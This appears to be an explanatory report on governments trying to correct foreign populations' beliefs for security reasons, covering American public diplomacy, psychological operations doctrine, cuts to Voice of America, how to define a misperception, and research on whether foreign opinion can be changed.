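# Governments using AI to correct the beliefs of foreign populations as a security measure

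## How governments address the public of other countries

Governments have long tried to shape what people in other countries think, and some now describe part of that work as correcting false beliefs that endanger their own security. In March 2026, the American Secretary of State told embassies to counter anti-American propaganda and to work with military psychological operations units to do so (Satter, *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*, 2026).

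Diplomats and psychological operations soldiers come from different traditions, but the terms for their work overlap. The US government also has no official definition of "information warfare", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress.

### The main terms

Public diplomacy is open communication by a government with the public of another country. A standard example is the Fulbright programme, which pays for students and scholars to study abroad. About 160,000 students have taken part since the Cold War, according to the Gates Global Policy Center's *Reputational Security* (2022), a set of background papers for a conference on American communication abroad. State broadcasting also counts if listeners know who pays for it. The Voice of America (VOA), the US government's main foreign broadcaster, reached more than 300 million people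 in 2021.

Exchange programs build deep ties with a few people but may take a generation to show results. Broadcasts reach millions quickly but without personal contact, and they have little effect unless audiences find them credible. According to the Gates Global Policy Center, foreign audiences responded well when Americans spoke candidly about civil rights unrest and Watergate, but pushed back after September 2001, when American leaders tried a "hard sell" of a polished national image without addressing the sources of Arab and Muslim discontent.

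Propaganda is the organised spreading of an idea or narrative to influence an audience. Its content may be true, slanted or false, and its sponsor may be open or hidden. Officials tend to use the word only for the other side's messages, as Rubio did. One Russian example is the campaign that researchers call Doppelgänger, in which a Russian company, the Social Design Agency, spread pro-Russian narratives through websites that imitated those of real news media, think tanks and government agencies. RAND, an American policy institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, describes the campaign in its research summary *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*.

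Psychological operations, or PSYOP, are planned military messaging that aims to influence foreign audiences. The classic form is the leaflet drop, which armies used heavily in the Second World War. In late November 2025, the Washington Post reported that the White House was considering a leaflet drop over Venezuela as part of its pressure on President Nicolás Maduro (DefenseScoop, 2025). The American military command for that region says it runs "persistent" information operations, a broader category than leaflets, in more than a dozen countries.

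Perception management is an older American military term for conveying or withholding information to shape what foreigners believe and do. It is broader than PSYOP because it includes display and silence as well as messages. For example, an air force might let photographers see its bombers arrive at one base while hiding a second deployment elsewhere. Every picture would be genuine, but the rival would still form the estimate the air force wanted. Current doctrine covers much of this under "influence". *Leveraging Information (in Military Operations)*, from the commercial military handbook publisher The Lightning Press, reproduces text that includes choosing strategic bombers for the impression they make, changing how visible an operation is, and outright deception.

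A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, translate and hold conversations. RAND's researchers mention a familiar example, OpenAI's ChatGPT, as a tool that large parts of the U.S. Defense Department could share. Unlike a leaflet, which gives every reader the same text, a language model can answer each reader separately in their own language.

### The official American definitions

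The American military has renamed its psychological operations twice in fifteen years. In December 2010, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense replaced the term with "military information support operations" (MISO). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on the subject, *Joint Publication 3-13.2* (2010), then adopted the new term throughout, stating that it described the activities more accurately.

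Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, restored the name "psychological operations" on 2 December 2025. In his memorandum, *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), he wrote that officials had dropped the name in 2010 partly to free the work from "misleading or negative connotations". He argued that the old name fits the function better, removes confusion and serves his priorities of restoring deterrence and reviving the "warrior ethos". The order took effect at once, with full implementation due by 30 September 2026. Older statutes still use MISO, and Hegseth specified that the two terms mean the same thing, so the change brought no new legal powers.

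The memorandum also defines psychological operations as conveying "selected information and indicators" to foreign audiences to influence "the emotions, motives, objective reasoning, and ultimately the behavior" of foreign governments, organisations, groups and individuals in ways that favour the department's objectives. "Objective reasoning" is the only phrase in the definition that relates to truth. An operation succeeds if the audience behaves in a way that suits the sender. Because the sender selects the information, a leaflet can meet this definition whether it corrects a false rumour or leaves in place an error that is useful to the sender.

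The broader doctrine is also concerned with perceptions because they shape behaviour. Joint Publication 3-04, *Information in Joint Operations* (2022), sets out how all the American armed services are to use information. In the passage that RAND quotes, the purpose is "to affect the perceptions, attitudes, decision making, and behavior of relevant actors". These can be individuals, groups, populations or automated systems. The Lightning Press' summary of the doctrine, *JP 3-04, Information in Joint Forces (2022)*, describes the military using information to "assure, deter, compel, and force" behaviour that supports American interests.

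American military doctrine includes correcting errors. Joint Publication 3-04 separates a task called "inform" from a task called "influence". In the extract from The Lightning Press, informing means releasing accurate and timely information, and one of its stated purposes is to counter misinformation, but the information is also meant to build public understanding of and support for military objectives. Public affairs officers, the military's press staff, do most of the informing, and psychological operations units support them.

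The paragraph on "influence" does not mention accuracy or error. Commanders are to consider the likely psychological effect of everything they do, and to plan their actions so that foreign actors maintain, avoid or change some behaviour. They may not aim this work at American audiences. So influence is the main job of the soldiers whom Rubio named as partners for his embassies, and correcting errors is at most a supporting duty.

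### Who does the work

Foreign ministries address foreign publics openly, through embassies, exchange programmes and press offices. State broadcasters produce news and other programmes for listeners abroad, with varying degrees of freedom from the governments that pay for them. Military units run psychological operations in war and, increasingly, outside it. Intelligence services can take over where a government wants to hide its role. Contractors sell all of these bodies skills that they lack, and the Social Design Agency is an example of how extensively a private company can handle a government's messaging. These roles overlap in the United States, where teams of PSYOP soldiers were already working from American embassies before 2010. The Pentagon has a Principal Information Operations Advisor, whose duties include coordinating with the State Department and the intelligence agencies and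 reducing the risk that messages for foreigners reach Americans. RAND's researchers nonetheless found coordination difficult at every level, starting with the terms used. Commentators in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, raised a more basic problem with the March 2026 cable, which is that the Defense Department has "very different goals" from the State Department.

### American closures and cuts since 2024

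The United States spent little on civilian efforts to reach foreign publics even before the recent cuts. In 2020, broadcasting and public diplomacy together received about 0.03 percent of federal spending, according to the Gates Global Policy Center. Two of the best-known bodies doing this work have since closed or shrunk.

The first was the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda. It grew out of a unit that worked against terrorist messaging online, and in 2016 it turned to falsehoods from governments such as Russia's and China's, according to The Kyiv Independent. Congress did not renew its mandate, which expired in December 2024, and the department moved its work to a new office, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office. Rubio closed that office in April 2025, accusing it of censorship and of wasting public money,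 according to The Japan Times (2025). He put all 40 staff on paid leave. The department had dismissed about 80 contractors the month before, according to The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation*.

The censorship charge is still disputed. In *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2025), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called the center "an un-American assault on free speech". The State Department promised proof and released internal files in 2026. *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026) argues that the files show something other than censorship.

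By October 2026 the department had explained to Congress a new approach to counter-propaganda, built around influencers and decentralised effort, and some analysis of foreign propaganda appears to have survived, according to Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026).

VOA still exists, but at a fraction of its former size. President Trump ordered cuts to its parent body, the US Agency for Global Media, on 14 March 2025, and the agency put 1,042 full-time VOA employees on leave. A year later, a federal judge ordered them back to work, calling the effort to dismantle the broadcaster "arbitrary and capricious" (Michigan Public, 2026). An appeals court suspended that order on 31 March 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), VOA then had money from Congress and staff on full pay, but the administration had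 told the staff to stay away.

Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* is the most detailed record of what followed, though it comes from campaigners against the closure. VOA worked in 49 languages before the cuts and was broadcasting in eight by October 2026. Its English website returned on 5 October, after nearly 19 months, with translations of stories from the remaining services, but English broadcasts had not resumed. The campaigners also cite a September report by the State Department's inspector general, which found that the agency could not show it had properly weighed the costs and benefits of its cuts. The government told the court in October that its policies had changed so much since March 2025 that parts of the lawsuits no longer mattered.

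Control of Voice of America (VOA) is also in dispute. The law protects VOA's journalists from political interference, and this protection is the main thing that separates their reporting from propaganda. In November 2026 a federal appeals court held that officials had no authority to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz, without the approval of an independent, bipartisan board (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026). The committee filed briefs supporting the broadcasters. In a separate case, VOA journalists accuse the administration of restricting their reporting based on viewpoint.

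Sarah Rogers, who released the files on the Global Engagement Center, is the president's nominee to run VOA's parent agency. At her hearing in July, she said she was open to restoring more language services but gave few specifics. Senators voted 12 to 9 on 1 December 2026 to advance her nomination (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Readout*, 2026).

The military has meanwhile been rebuilding its psychological operations. On 2 April 2026 the Army's special operations school graduated the first class in what it describes as a transformation of the field. Wasickanin (2026), in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare*, traces the effort to a realisation that adversaries are outmanoeuvring the United States in this area. One class is weak evidence of scale, but together with the closures and the March cable it suggests that American communication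 with foreign publics is moving towards the military, which by its own definition measures success by behaviour.

When a government changes the beliefs of a foreign public, it may be correcting them or only serving its own interests. Two open questions are how to distinguish these cases and what happens when AI is used to change the beliefs of millions of people at once.

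## What counts as a misperception, and who decides

A government can correct a foreign belief only if the belief is wrong. Some beliefs are easy to test, but many of those that worry governments most, such as the belief that a neighbour is planning to attack, are close to impossible to test.

### The definition

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the American political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler define a misperception as a belief about a matter of fact that is "not supported by clear evidence and expert opinion". Later research has built on this definition. They wanted a looser standard than true or false because politicians who argue about a policy also argue about the facts behind it, whereas surveys of political knowledge usually ask questions with clear answers, such as how Congress overrides a veto. The definition therefore covers unsubstantiated beliefs as well as plainly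 false ones.

American forces found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, and some Americans concluded that Saddam Hussein had hidden or moved them beforehand. Other researchers had treated that conclusion as one interpretation of the agreed fact that no weapons were found. Nyhan and Reifler classed it as a misperception because it went against the evidence in the Duelfer Report, the official American account of the search, and the Bush administration did not directly dispute that evidence.

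Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler (2017), in *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions*, count a factual belief as a misperception if it is false or contradicts the best publicly available evidence. Most beliefs that meet one criterion meet both, but a belief can meet only one when the evidence is secret, which is common in military matters.

A government needs a stricter standard than a researcher does for calling a belief a misperception, because it acts on the label. It should use the term only for a belief about a matter of fact that the best available evidence contradicts. A belief with no good evidence on either side is unproven, and a government that "corrects" it is taking a side in an open question. Flynn and colleagues warn that rumours and conspiracy theories sometimes turn out to be true.

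Misperception also differs from ignorance. Someone who has never thought about a question holds no false belief about it but may still answer it wrongly in a poll. *Measuring Misperceptions* attributes many apparent misperceptions to guessing. According to the paper, even people who say they are highly certain of a wrong answer are mostly making "miseducated" guesses, and less certain people are guessing almost blindly. So if half of a foreign population gets a poll question wrong, far fewer than half may hold the false belief with any conviction.

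### Five kinds of belief

In international relations, "misperception" has a wider meaning, which comes largely from the American political scientist Robert Jervis's book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). The Cove's *Book Review*, on an Australian Army website, quotes his conclusion that misperceptions were "a central cause of both world wars". In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis uses the term for mistaken inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgements of how others will react. He was writing mostly about leaders' beliefs about what their rivals wanted and would do, which are very different from answers to a survey question about weapons stockpiles.

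The difference matters because a government can present a much less certain claim as if it were a plain fact. Suppose country A keeps missiles in country C, and people in the region hold various beliefs about them.

| Kind of belief | Example | What could show that it is wrong | Does "misperception" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | A has missiles in C. | Photographs or an inspection | Well |
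| Causal claim | C's neighbours are rearming because of A's missiles. | Timing, and comparison with similar countries | Often, if the claim is precise |
| Judgement of intention | A keeps the missiles there in order to attack. | Records and conduct, which usually allow several readings | Only in extreme cases |
| Forecast | A will attack within five years. | Little, until the five years are over | Rarely |
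| Value judgement | A has no right to keep missiles there. | No evidence on its own | Not at all |

The philosophical debate over fact-checking involves the same distinctions. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, criticised journalists for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event and for treating a statement containing several facts as a single fact. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, separated facts that anyone can verify from claims about the future, which nobody can yet verify, and from claims about causes, which remain open to dispute.

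Beliefs about a state's intentions are even harder to judge. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) describes a state's intentions as how it feels it will act in many possible future situations. Usually no detailed plan exists, and the leaders themselves may not know what they would do. Jervis compares the evidence available to foreigners to a ball seen with one eye, because a golf ball close by and a basketball far away make the same image on the retina. Two careful observers can study the same evidence for years and still disagree, and he knew of no general rule for telling who was right.

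Opening the archives does not always settle whether a perception was correct. Before the First World War two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, argued in writing about what Germany wanted. Some eighty years later, Jervis wrote that historians still could not be sure whether the view that guided British policy was correct. Some cases are clear, and he had no doubt that the British politicians who tried to appease Hitler misread him completely. But he pointed out that Robert Vansittart, the Foreign Office official who read Hitler correctly, may have had no better evidence or reasoning than his opponents. One can judge a perception by how things turned out or by how sensible it was at the time, and the two judgments often differ.

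Forecasts are also hard to judge because they involve probability. An analyst who gives an event a 90 percent chance may be right even if it doesn't happen. Checking such a forecast requires many similar cases, and there are too few similar wars.

Facts cannot show that a value judgement is false. Someone who wants foreign bases out of her country is not mistaken in wanting that, though she may have false beliefs about what the bases do. Correcting those beliefs may not change her opinion. Flynn and colleagues describe a study in which giving Americans facts about the casualties and costs of the Iraq War did not change their views on whether the war was wise.

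### Vaccines, forests and war

The statement "this vaccine is safe" combines a factual claim about how often the vaccine harms people with a judgment that this rate is low enough. Trials and medical records can test the factual claim. The judgment depends on how dangerous the disease is and how much risk people will accept. For long-established vaccines, the evidence on the factual part is so one-sided that beliefs contradicting it can easily be called misperceptions. A standard example is the belief that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children.

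Evidence about a new vaccine or disease can change quickly. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report by the main American scientific advisory body, defines misinformation about science by the weight of accepted evidence "at the time". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists thought the virus spread through contaminated surfaces, but they later concluded that it spread through the air. A government that had corrected foreigners' beliefs about how the virus spread in the first months would have corrected some people who were right.

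Entorno Diario, a now-defunct Spanish-language news site linked to the Pentagon, attributed deforestation in Bolivia to China, a causal claim that is still disputed. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) found most of the site's individual facts accurate, but it also describes a user of the social network X who challenged this claim. Over four posts, with help from the network's AI assistant, Grok, the user concluded that the main cause was livestock, not Chinese demand specifically.

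That answer does not settle the matter, because China buys Bolivian beef. The evidence differs by product:

- **Soy.** Trase, which traces commodity supply chains, attributes 34,030 hectares of the forest and other natural land lost to Bolivian soy in 2021 to Bolivia's own market, 28,037 to Colombia and 21,832 to Peru. Chile, Argentina and Ecuador follow. Together these six markets account for about 94 percent of the 105,600 hectares that Global Canopy's *The hidden crisis of deforestation in Bolivia* (2023) gives as the year's total. China and every other buyer share the remaining 6 percent at most.
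- **Beef.** China took 84 percent of Bolivia's beef exports in 2020, according to Dialogue Earth's *Deforestation soars in Bolivia*, and those exports have grown many times over since 2012. A list of seven causes in Hill, in *The world needs to wake up*, puts a beef boom fired by exports to China first.

However, the first shipment of beef to China left only in August 2019. In Dialogue Earth's *Will exporting beef to China cause deforestation in Bolivia?*, the director of a Bolivian conservation foundation says the foundation had already found that livestock caused more than 60 percent of the country's deforestation between 2000 and 2013. In its article, Global Canopy puts most of the blame on the Bolivian government, which hands out clearing permits, approves illegal clearing after the fact and fines offenders about 20 US cents a hectare.

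Whether the belief that Chinese demand drives clearing is a misperception depends on what "drives" means. The evidence supports the claim that Chinese demand is one cause of recent clearing, but contradicts the claim that it explains the whole problem, or the part due to soy. Informed people still disagree about whether beef exports to China are now the largest single cause, so a government that announced an answer either way would be taking a side.

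"Country A seeks war" is the hardest of these examples to judge, because it can describe either what a state wants or what it will do when it sees no acceptable alternative. According to Jervis, Japan could have avoided war with the United States in 1941 only by giving up its domination of China, which its leaders regarded as close to national suicide. Japan chose war, but it might have preferred to keep China without one, so "Japan seeks war" would have been true of what it would do and doubtful as a description of what it wanted. Jervis adds that leaders who are unpleasantly surprised by another state usually think they misread its motives, when they may have misread its situation.

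### The plan in the drawer

Suppose most people in country B believe that country A plans a first strike on them. A's leaders sincerely deny it, but their defence ministry has a detailed plan for such a strike, which staff officers wrote long ago and update annually. After seeing polls from B, A's government considers a campaign to correct this belief. What should it tell people in B?

The belief "A plans a first strike" could mean several things. It is true if it means that A's military has a plan, but false if it means that A's leaders have decided to attack. It might also mean that A would attack in some circumstances, such as if its leaders became convinced that B was about to strike first. A leader's sincere assurance that she would not do so is weaker evidence than it seems, because she could be wrong about how she would act in a crisis, and her successor has promised nothing. Finally,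 the belief might be a forecast that A will attack, which should be judged by how likely an attack is.

The plan is evidence about A's intentions, but its strength depends on how many peaceful states keep similar plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in B initially think there is a 10 percent chance that A means to attack. Suppose 95 percent of states that mean to attack have such a plan, and so do 80 percent of those that do not, because general staffs write plans for almost everything. Of 1,000 states in A's position, 95 would have a plan and mean to attack, and 720 would have a plan but not mean to attack. Learning of the plan therefore raises the chance that A means to attack from 10 percent to 95 in 815, or about 12 percent. If only 10 percent of peaceful states had such plans, learning of it would raise the chance to 95 in 185, or about 51 percent.

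Someone in B who knew all the facts would believe that A has a written plan to attack, that its leaders do not now intend to use it, and that nobody, including those leaders, can be certain what they would do under pressure. If A sent the message "we have no plan to attack", it would be sincere if its author meant that A had not decided to attack, but many people in B would take it to mean that no written plan exists. They would then have replaced a partly true belief with a false one.

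Secrecy makes things worse. While A keeps its plan secret, the public evidence, including A's denials, may suggest that no plan exists. People in B who believe in the plan could then count as misinformed under Flynn and colleagues' wording, even though they are right, and only A's officials could know that.

### The sponsor as judge

The government that pays for a correction programme decides which foreign beliefs are errors. It usually has an interest in the answer, and no independent body checks its judgement. Even officials who believe what they say can spread falsehoods. In early 2003 the American government told the world that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and many foreigners doubted it. A sincere campaign that spring to correct their doubts would have taught them a falsehood.

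Rival governments also describe their own messaging as correction. In June 2022 China answered a speech by the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, with a long list of "falsehoods", each followed by a "reality check". The PRC Foreign Ministry published the list as *Reality Check* (2022), promising "facts and figures" for a worldwide audience. According to Wang's *Reality Check*, China's ambassador to New Zealand sent it to people there as a "clarification". By its stated purpose, the document is a correction programme.

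Few of the first "falsehoods" the ministry lists are plain factual claims. One is Blinken's view that China poses the most serious long-term challenge to the international order, which is a judgement about intentions and importance. Another is the American statement that the United States does not seek conflict or a new Cold War, so the ministry is calling a rival government's account of its own intentions false. A third, that American democracy is a powerful asset and that the future belongs to those who believe in freedom, is part value judgement and part forecast. The ministry's replies do contain facts that an outsider could check, such as the number of sanctions Washington has imposed or the money it owes the United Nations. But a reader could confirm all of them and still reject the ministry's conclusion that the United States is the largest source of disruption in the world. The ministry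 also wrote that China "always will be" a defender of the international order, a claim about the future that no reader can check.

Russia uses similar language in its *Doctrine of Information Security* (Russian Federation, 2016). The listed national interests include "providing the Russian and international community with reliable information" on state policy and on Moscow's "official position" on important events. Russia also complains in the document of biased coverage in foreign media. Its 2000 doctrine already included the aim of conveying "trustworthy information" to the international public. Under the 2016 wording, a broadcaster could provide "reliable information" by accurately reporting an official position that is false.

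A foreign reader cannot tell from the wording alone which government to believe, but a government's conduct at home offers some help. A government that suppresses contrary evidence removes the means of showing that it is wrong. *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (2026), an analysis of the doctrine and its effects, describes website blocking, deliberate slowing of traffic and pressure on platforms inside Russia. It finds these consistent with a doctrine that treats "reliable" information as a matter of security.

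Open societies also spread falsehoods abroad. In June 2024 a Chinese spokesman urged Washington to stop spreading false information, after Reuters reported that the American military had run a smear campaign against China during the pandemic. *Foreign ministry* (2024), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, described the smear campaign as one against vaccines. Beijing had its own interest in complaining, but the complaint was based on reporting by Reuters, which is independent of both governments.

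### How far outside checks reach

The best reply to the worry that a government will judge misperceptions in its own interest is that some facts can be established without relying on its word. For example, Trase, which published figures on Bolivian soy, had a view on deforestation but no obvious stake in the contest between Washington and Beijing. Its figures weakened one side's account, though nobody designed them to. Evidence is also stronger when it comes from the party it embarrasses, as with the Duelfer Report, in which American investigators undercut their own government's case for war.

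Outside checkers make mistakes too. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that scientists and fact-checkers often disagree, that a consensus can change and that agreement may reflect shared bias. Without a reliable way to establish truth, they warn, "misinformation" can come to mean whatever the researcher finds objectionable. They were writing about academics, who usually have less at stake than a foreign ministry. The National Academies acknowledge that consensus partly reflects who has power and resources.

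Amazeen (2015) defended fact-checking in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replying that Uscinski and Butler had taken some of their examples from organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently. Uscinski answered that agreement among checkers proves little, since they may share the same politics. This is a fair objection, but it applies much less to checkers who come from opposing sides or have no side. If Chinese, American and Bolivian researchers all arrived at the same figure for soy, shared politics would be a poor explanation.

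Independent checking therefore works well for plain facts and precisely stated causal claims. It helps somewhat with forecasts, because checkers can test a forecaster's past record. It helps least with intentions, because the decisive evidence is either secret or does not yet exist. Inspectors can confirm that A has taken its missiles out of C, but not whether A would bring them back in a crisis, which A's own leaders may not know.

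## Why governments treat foreign beliefs as a security matter

A government that corrects foreign beliefs to protect its own security relies on an argument with five premises:

1. People in another country hold a false belief.
2. The belief creates a danger for the government, such as hostility, recruitment by its enemies, the loss of a military base or a war.
3. The government can change the belief.
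4. Changing the belief reduces the danger.
5. The means of changing it are acceptable.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. An official who is 80 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 percent sure that they all hold. The first premise, that the belief is false, depends on who judges it, and the last, that the means are acceptable, is partly a matter of law and ethics. The other three are claims about cause and effect, and researchers have tested parts of each.

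### The March 2026 cable

In a cable to American embassies and consulates on 30 March 2026, Rubio wrote that foreign influence operations and falsehoods "pose a direct threat to U.S. national security" and feed hostility to American interests, according to Satter's report for Reuters. He set five goals: countering hostile messages, expanding access to information, exposing what adversaries do, elevating local voices that support American interests, and "telling America's story".

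In his cable, Rubio told embassies to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders. Klonick (2026) writes in *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* that this would make US-funded messages feel local instead of centrally directed. Rubio also recommended X, which he called "innovative", and its Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context or corrections to other people's posts. He suggested other AI tools without naming them, and did not explain what the psychological operations units would do. The State Department defended the cable, promising to use "every tool in our diplomatic toolkit" while protecting Americans' free expression.

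Only part of this concern is about false beliefs. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site, quotes Rubio describing foreign campaigns that "shift blame to the United States" and "promote alternative worldviews antithetical to America's interests". Such messages are not necessarily false, since blame is sometimes deserved and a worldview consists mostly of values. Readers abroad noticed the breadth of the order. The Chinese news site Newsgd presented it as an attempt to sway international opinion and wrote of "so-called foreign propaganda".

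The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Russia, China and Iran, welcomed the cable. FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026) argues that embassies are suited to the work because their staff have contacts in the country and know its media. The cooperation with the military also has precedents. In the 1990s a psychological operations unit worked with the American embassy in Colombia against the drug trade, and the State Department later used local influencers against the Islamic State. However, FDD's analysts warn that messages can backfire if they do not fit local attitudes or look manipulative.

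Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, doubts that diplomats and soldiers can share the task. The military usually wants a specific effect in a limited area, whereas the State Department wants to win friends over many years. He gives an example from the war with Iran, when the CIA planted a false story that a downed airman had already been found and was leaving by land while American forces were still rescuing him. Uren sees this as a well-contained deception that was unlikely to harm civilians. But diplomats rely above all on being believed, and they put that at risk by working with people whose job sometimes includes lying. The two departments have clashed over this before, when State Department officials objected to the fake accounts in the Pentagon's pandemic campaign against China's vaccine.

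Uren also thinks the suggested tools are weak. Community Notes check individual claims but don't expose the network of accounts behind them. A note needs agreement among its raters, so a hostile group can block one by faking a dispute. Each embassy would also face well-funded campaigns that have run for years, and would do so without support from the central office that Rubio closed in 2025.

Klonick's objection concerns X. American platforms used to resist governments that wanted to use them for state messaging, but she argues that they have lost this independence. Elon Musk, who owns X, has worked for the Trump administration. Foreign readers who know this have reason to distrust even accurate corrections on X.

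When Congress asked the State Department to explain its strategy, lawmakers were visibly wary of the methods the administration was using as elections approached, according to Intelligence Online.

### Whether false beliefs abroad are dangerous

The strongest argument that foreign beliefs can be dangerous is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. A state that feels unsafe buys weapons to defend itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure of its intentions, and most weapons that defend can also attack, so the neighbour buys weapons too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and less safe, although neither wanted to attack.

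A simple game with invented numbers shows how much depends on belief. Countries A and B each choose whether to arm or hold back, and the outcomes are worth the following to B:

| | A holds back | A arms |
|---|---|---|
| **B holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **B arms** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, are each deciding whether to arm. B's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if only B arms, 2 if both arm, and 0 if only A arms. Holding back is better for B on average only if the chance that A will hold back is above two thirds. If B puts that chance at 80 percent, it expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from arming, so it holds back. If B puts it at 50 percent, it expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from arming, so it arms. If A always meant to hold back, B's pessimism alone has started an arms race.

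This supports the claim that a false belief can be dangerous even when nobody is malicious. It also shows why messages may not help. Suppose the values are the same for A, and A has secretly decided to arm. A still gets 3 if B holds back and only 2 if B arms, so it wants B to think that A is peaceful. An aggressive A and a peaceful A would therefore send the same reassuring message, and B learns nothing from it. B would learn something if A did something that would put an aggressive state at a disadvantage, such as letting inspectors in or scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for attack.

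The game also treats each country as a single mind. In practice, the beliefs of leaders and generals matter most, and they have their own intelligence reports. The public's beliefs matter if they push leaders towards arming or make it hard for them to compromise.

Most of the danger Rubio described is more ordinary hostility, and its cause is harder to establish. FDD's main example is Niger, which ended its military agreement with the United States after a coup in 2023. The United States lost a base that had cost $280 million. Russian influence operations had begun in Niger by 2020, and after the coup a group created by the Russian Foreign Ministry handed out Russian flags at protests. FDD's analysts claim only that these operations "helped create the conditions" for the break, which is reasonable. But the coup also brought in military rulers who could have had their own reasons for changing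 partners, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the Russian campaign. It is also unclear whether a false belief was involved, since FDD describes anti-American feeling but identifies no error that the United States could have corrected.

FDD's Taiwanese example fits the argument better. China forged documents claiming that the United States had created biological warfare laboratories on the island, to persuade people there that America was an unreliable partner. The claim was false and concerned a military ally, and it reportedly became a significant theme in Taiwan's media. The next things to find out would be how many people believed it and whether it changed their view of the alliance.

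Hostility may also come from accurate beliefs. In *Anti-Americanism and Anti-Interventionism in Arabic Twitter Discourses*, Jamal, Keohane and colleagues analysed Arabic tweets about the United States and Iran from 2012 and 2013, comparing reactions to events that included possible American intervention in Syria, the removal of Egypt's president Mohamed Morsi and Hurricane Sandy in the United States. When the United States was influencing Middle Eastern affairs, 95 to 99 percent of reactions were negative, according to Princeton University's *Arabic tweets point to U.S. influence as fuel for anti-Americanism* (2014). Of the tweets that offered an opinion about the hurricane, nearly 30 percent expressed concern for Americans, defended them or praised their government's response. Twitter users are not a random sample of Arabs, and people who dislike American policy may still have false beliefs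 about it. But the difference between the two reactions suggests that much of the anger was about what the United States did in the region.

*The Enemy of My Enemy Is Not My Friend* studied Arabic posts from 2014 and 2015 and found that users who disliked the Islamic State were also more likely to dislike the United States. Some saw both as outside powers meddling in the region. Others falsely claimed that the two were secretly working together, an error that a correction programme might target. But the study suggests that intense dislike of the United States makes such theories easier to accept. If hostility causes the false belief, correcting the belief leaves the hostility in place, and people may find another theory to express it.

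Bean and Comor, in *America's "Engagement" Delusion*, criticise American public diplomacy for borrowing from corporate marketing and ignoring the historical roots of anti-Americanism. According to *Conspiracy, misinformation and public diplomacy*, which examines the State Department's attempts to debunk rumours, officials tended to see Arabs and Muslims as paranoid. That view is insulting, and officials who assume their critics are deluded are less likely to notice when a critic is right.

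### Whether a government can change foreign beliefs

The State Department's Digital Outreach Team, which ran from 2006, was close to a pure correction programme. Its ten civil servants joined discussions on Middle Eastern websites. They were American citizens of Arab, Pakistani and Persian descent, and they posted under their real names in Arabic, Urdu and Persian, according to Stanford CDDRL. Karen Hughes, who ran the department's public diplomacy at the time, said the team answered misinformation and rumours "with facts" and was open about working for the department, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy.

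In *Public Diplomacy 2.0* (2012), Khatib, Dutton and Thelwall studied the team's work in Arabic discussions of President Obama's speech to the Muslim world in Cairo on 4 June 2009. They coded posts by the team and other users for theme, stance, tone and type of argument. According to a summary by Whalen, a law student, the team mostly argued logically and presented the United States favourably. Other users replied with emotional attacks on the speech and American policy, and the team's posts seemed to produce more negativity.

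This finding is suggestive, but the study had no comparison group. The team chose forums where people were already angry, so later posts might have been negative even if the team had not taken part. Users with milder views may have kept quiet because they felt outnumbered, in which case the posts reveal little about silent readers whom the team might have persuaded. The study also found that the team sometimes relied too much on technicalities. Its ten members had to check every fact before posting, so they could not keep up with opponents who checked nothing. Language models largely remove this limit.

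Better evidence on attitudes comes from visits by national leaders. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) combined the travels of 15 leaders from nine countries over 11 years with surveys in 38 host countries. It compared 32,456 people interviewed just before or just after a visit began. The survey dates were unrelated to the visits, so the two groups should have been otherwise alike. People interviewed after a visit began approved more of the visiting leader. The effect did not disappear at once, and it was larger when the news media covered the leader's public diplomacy. In most cases, visitors from militarily stronger countries had no advantage.

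This is strong evidence that open communication can improve a foreign leader's standing, but it doesn't show that anyone corrected a false belief. People in the host country may think better of a visiting president after seeing her at a hospital or a football match without learning anything new about her country's policies.

State media can also persuade. American officials say China spends about $40 billion a year on propaganda, according to IANS's *US vows stronger push against Chinese propaganda* (2026), but spending is a poor measure of influence. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior* (Mattingly and colleagues, 2024) measured influence directly by randomly assigning people in 19 countries on six continents to see real messages from the Chinese government's foreign media, from the American equivalent, from both or from neither. The Chinese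 messages strengthened the view that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership, and roughly tripled the share of people who preferred China's political model to America's. The American messages were persuasive too, but less so when people saw both.

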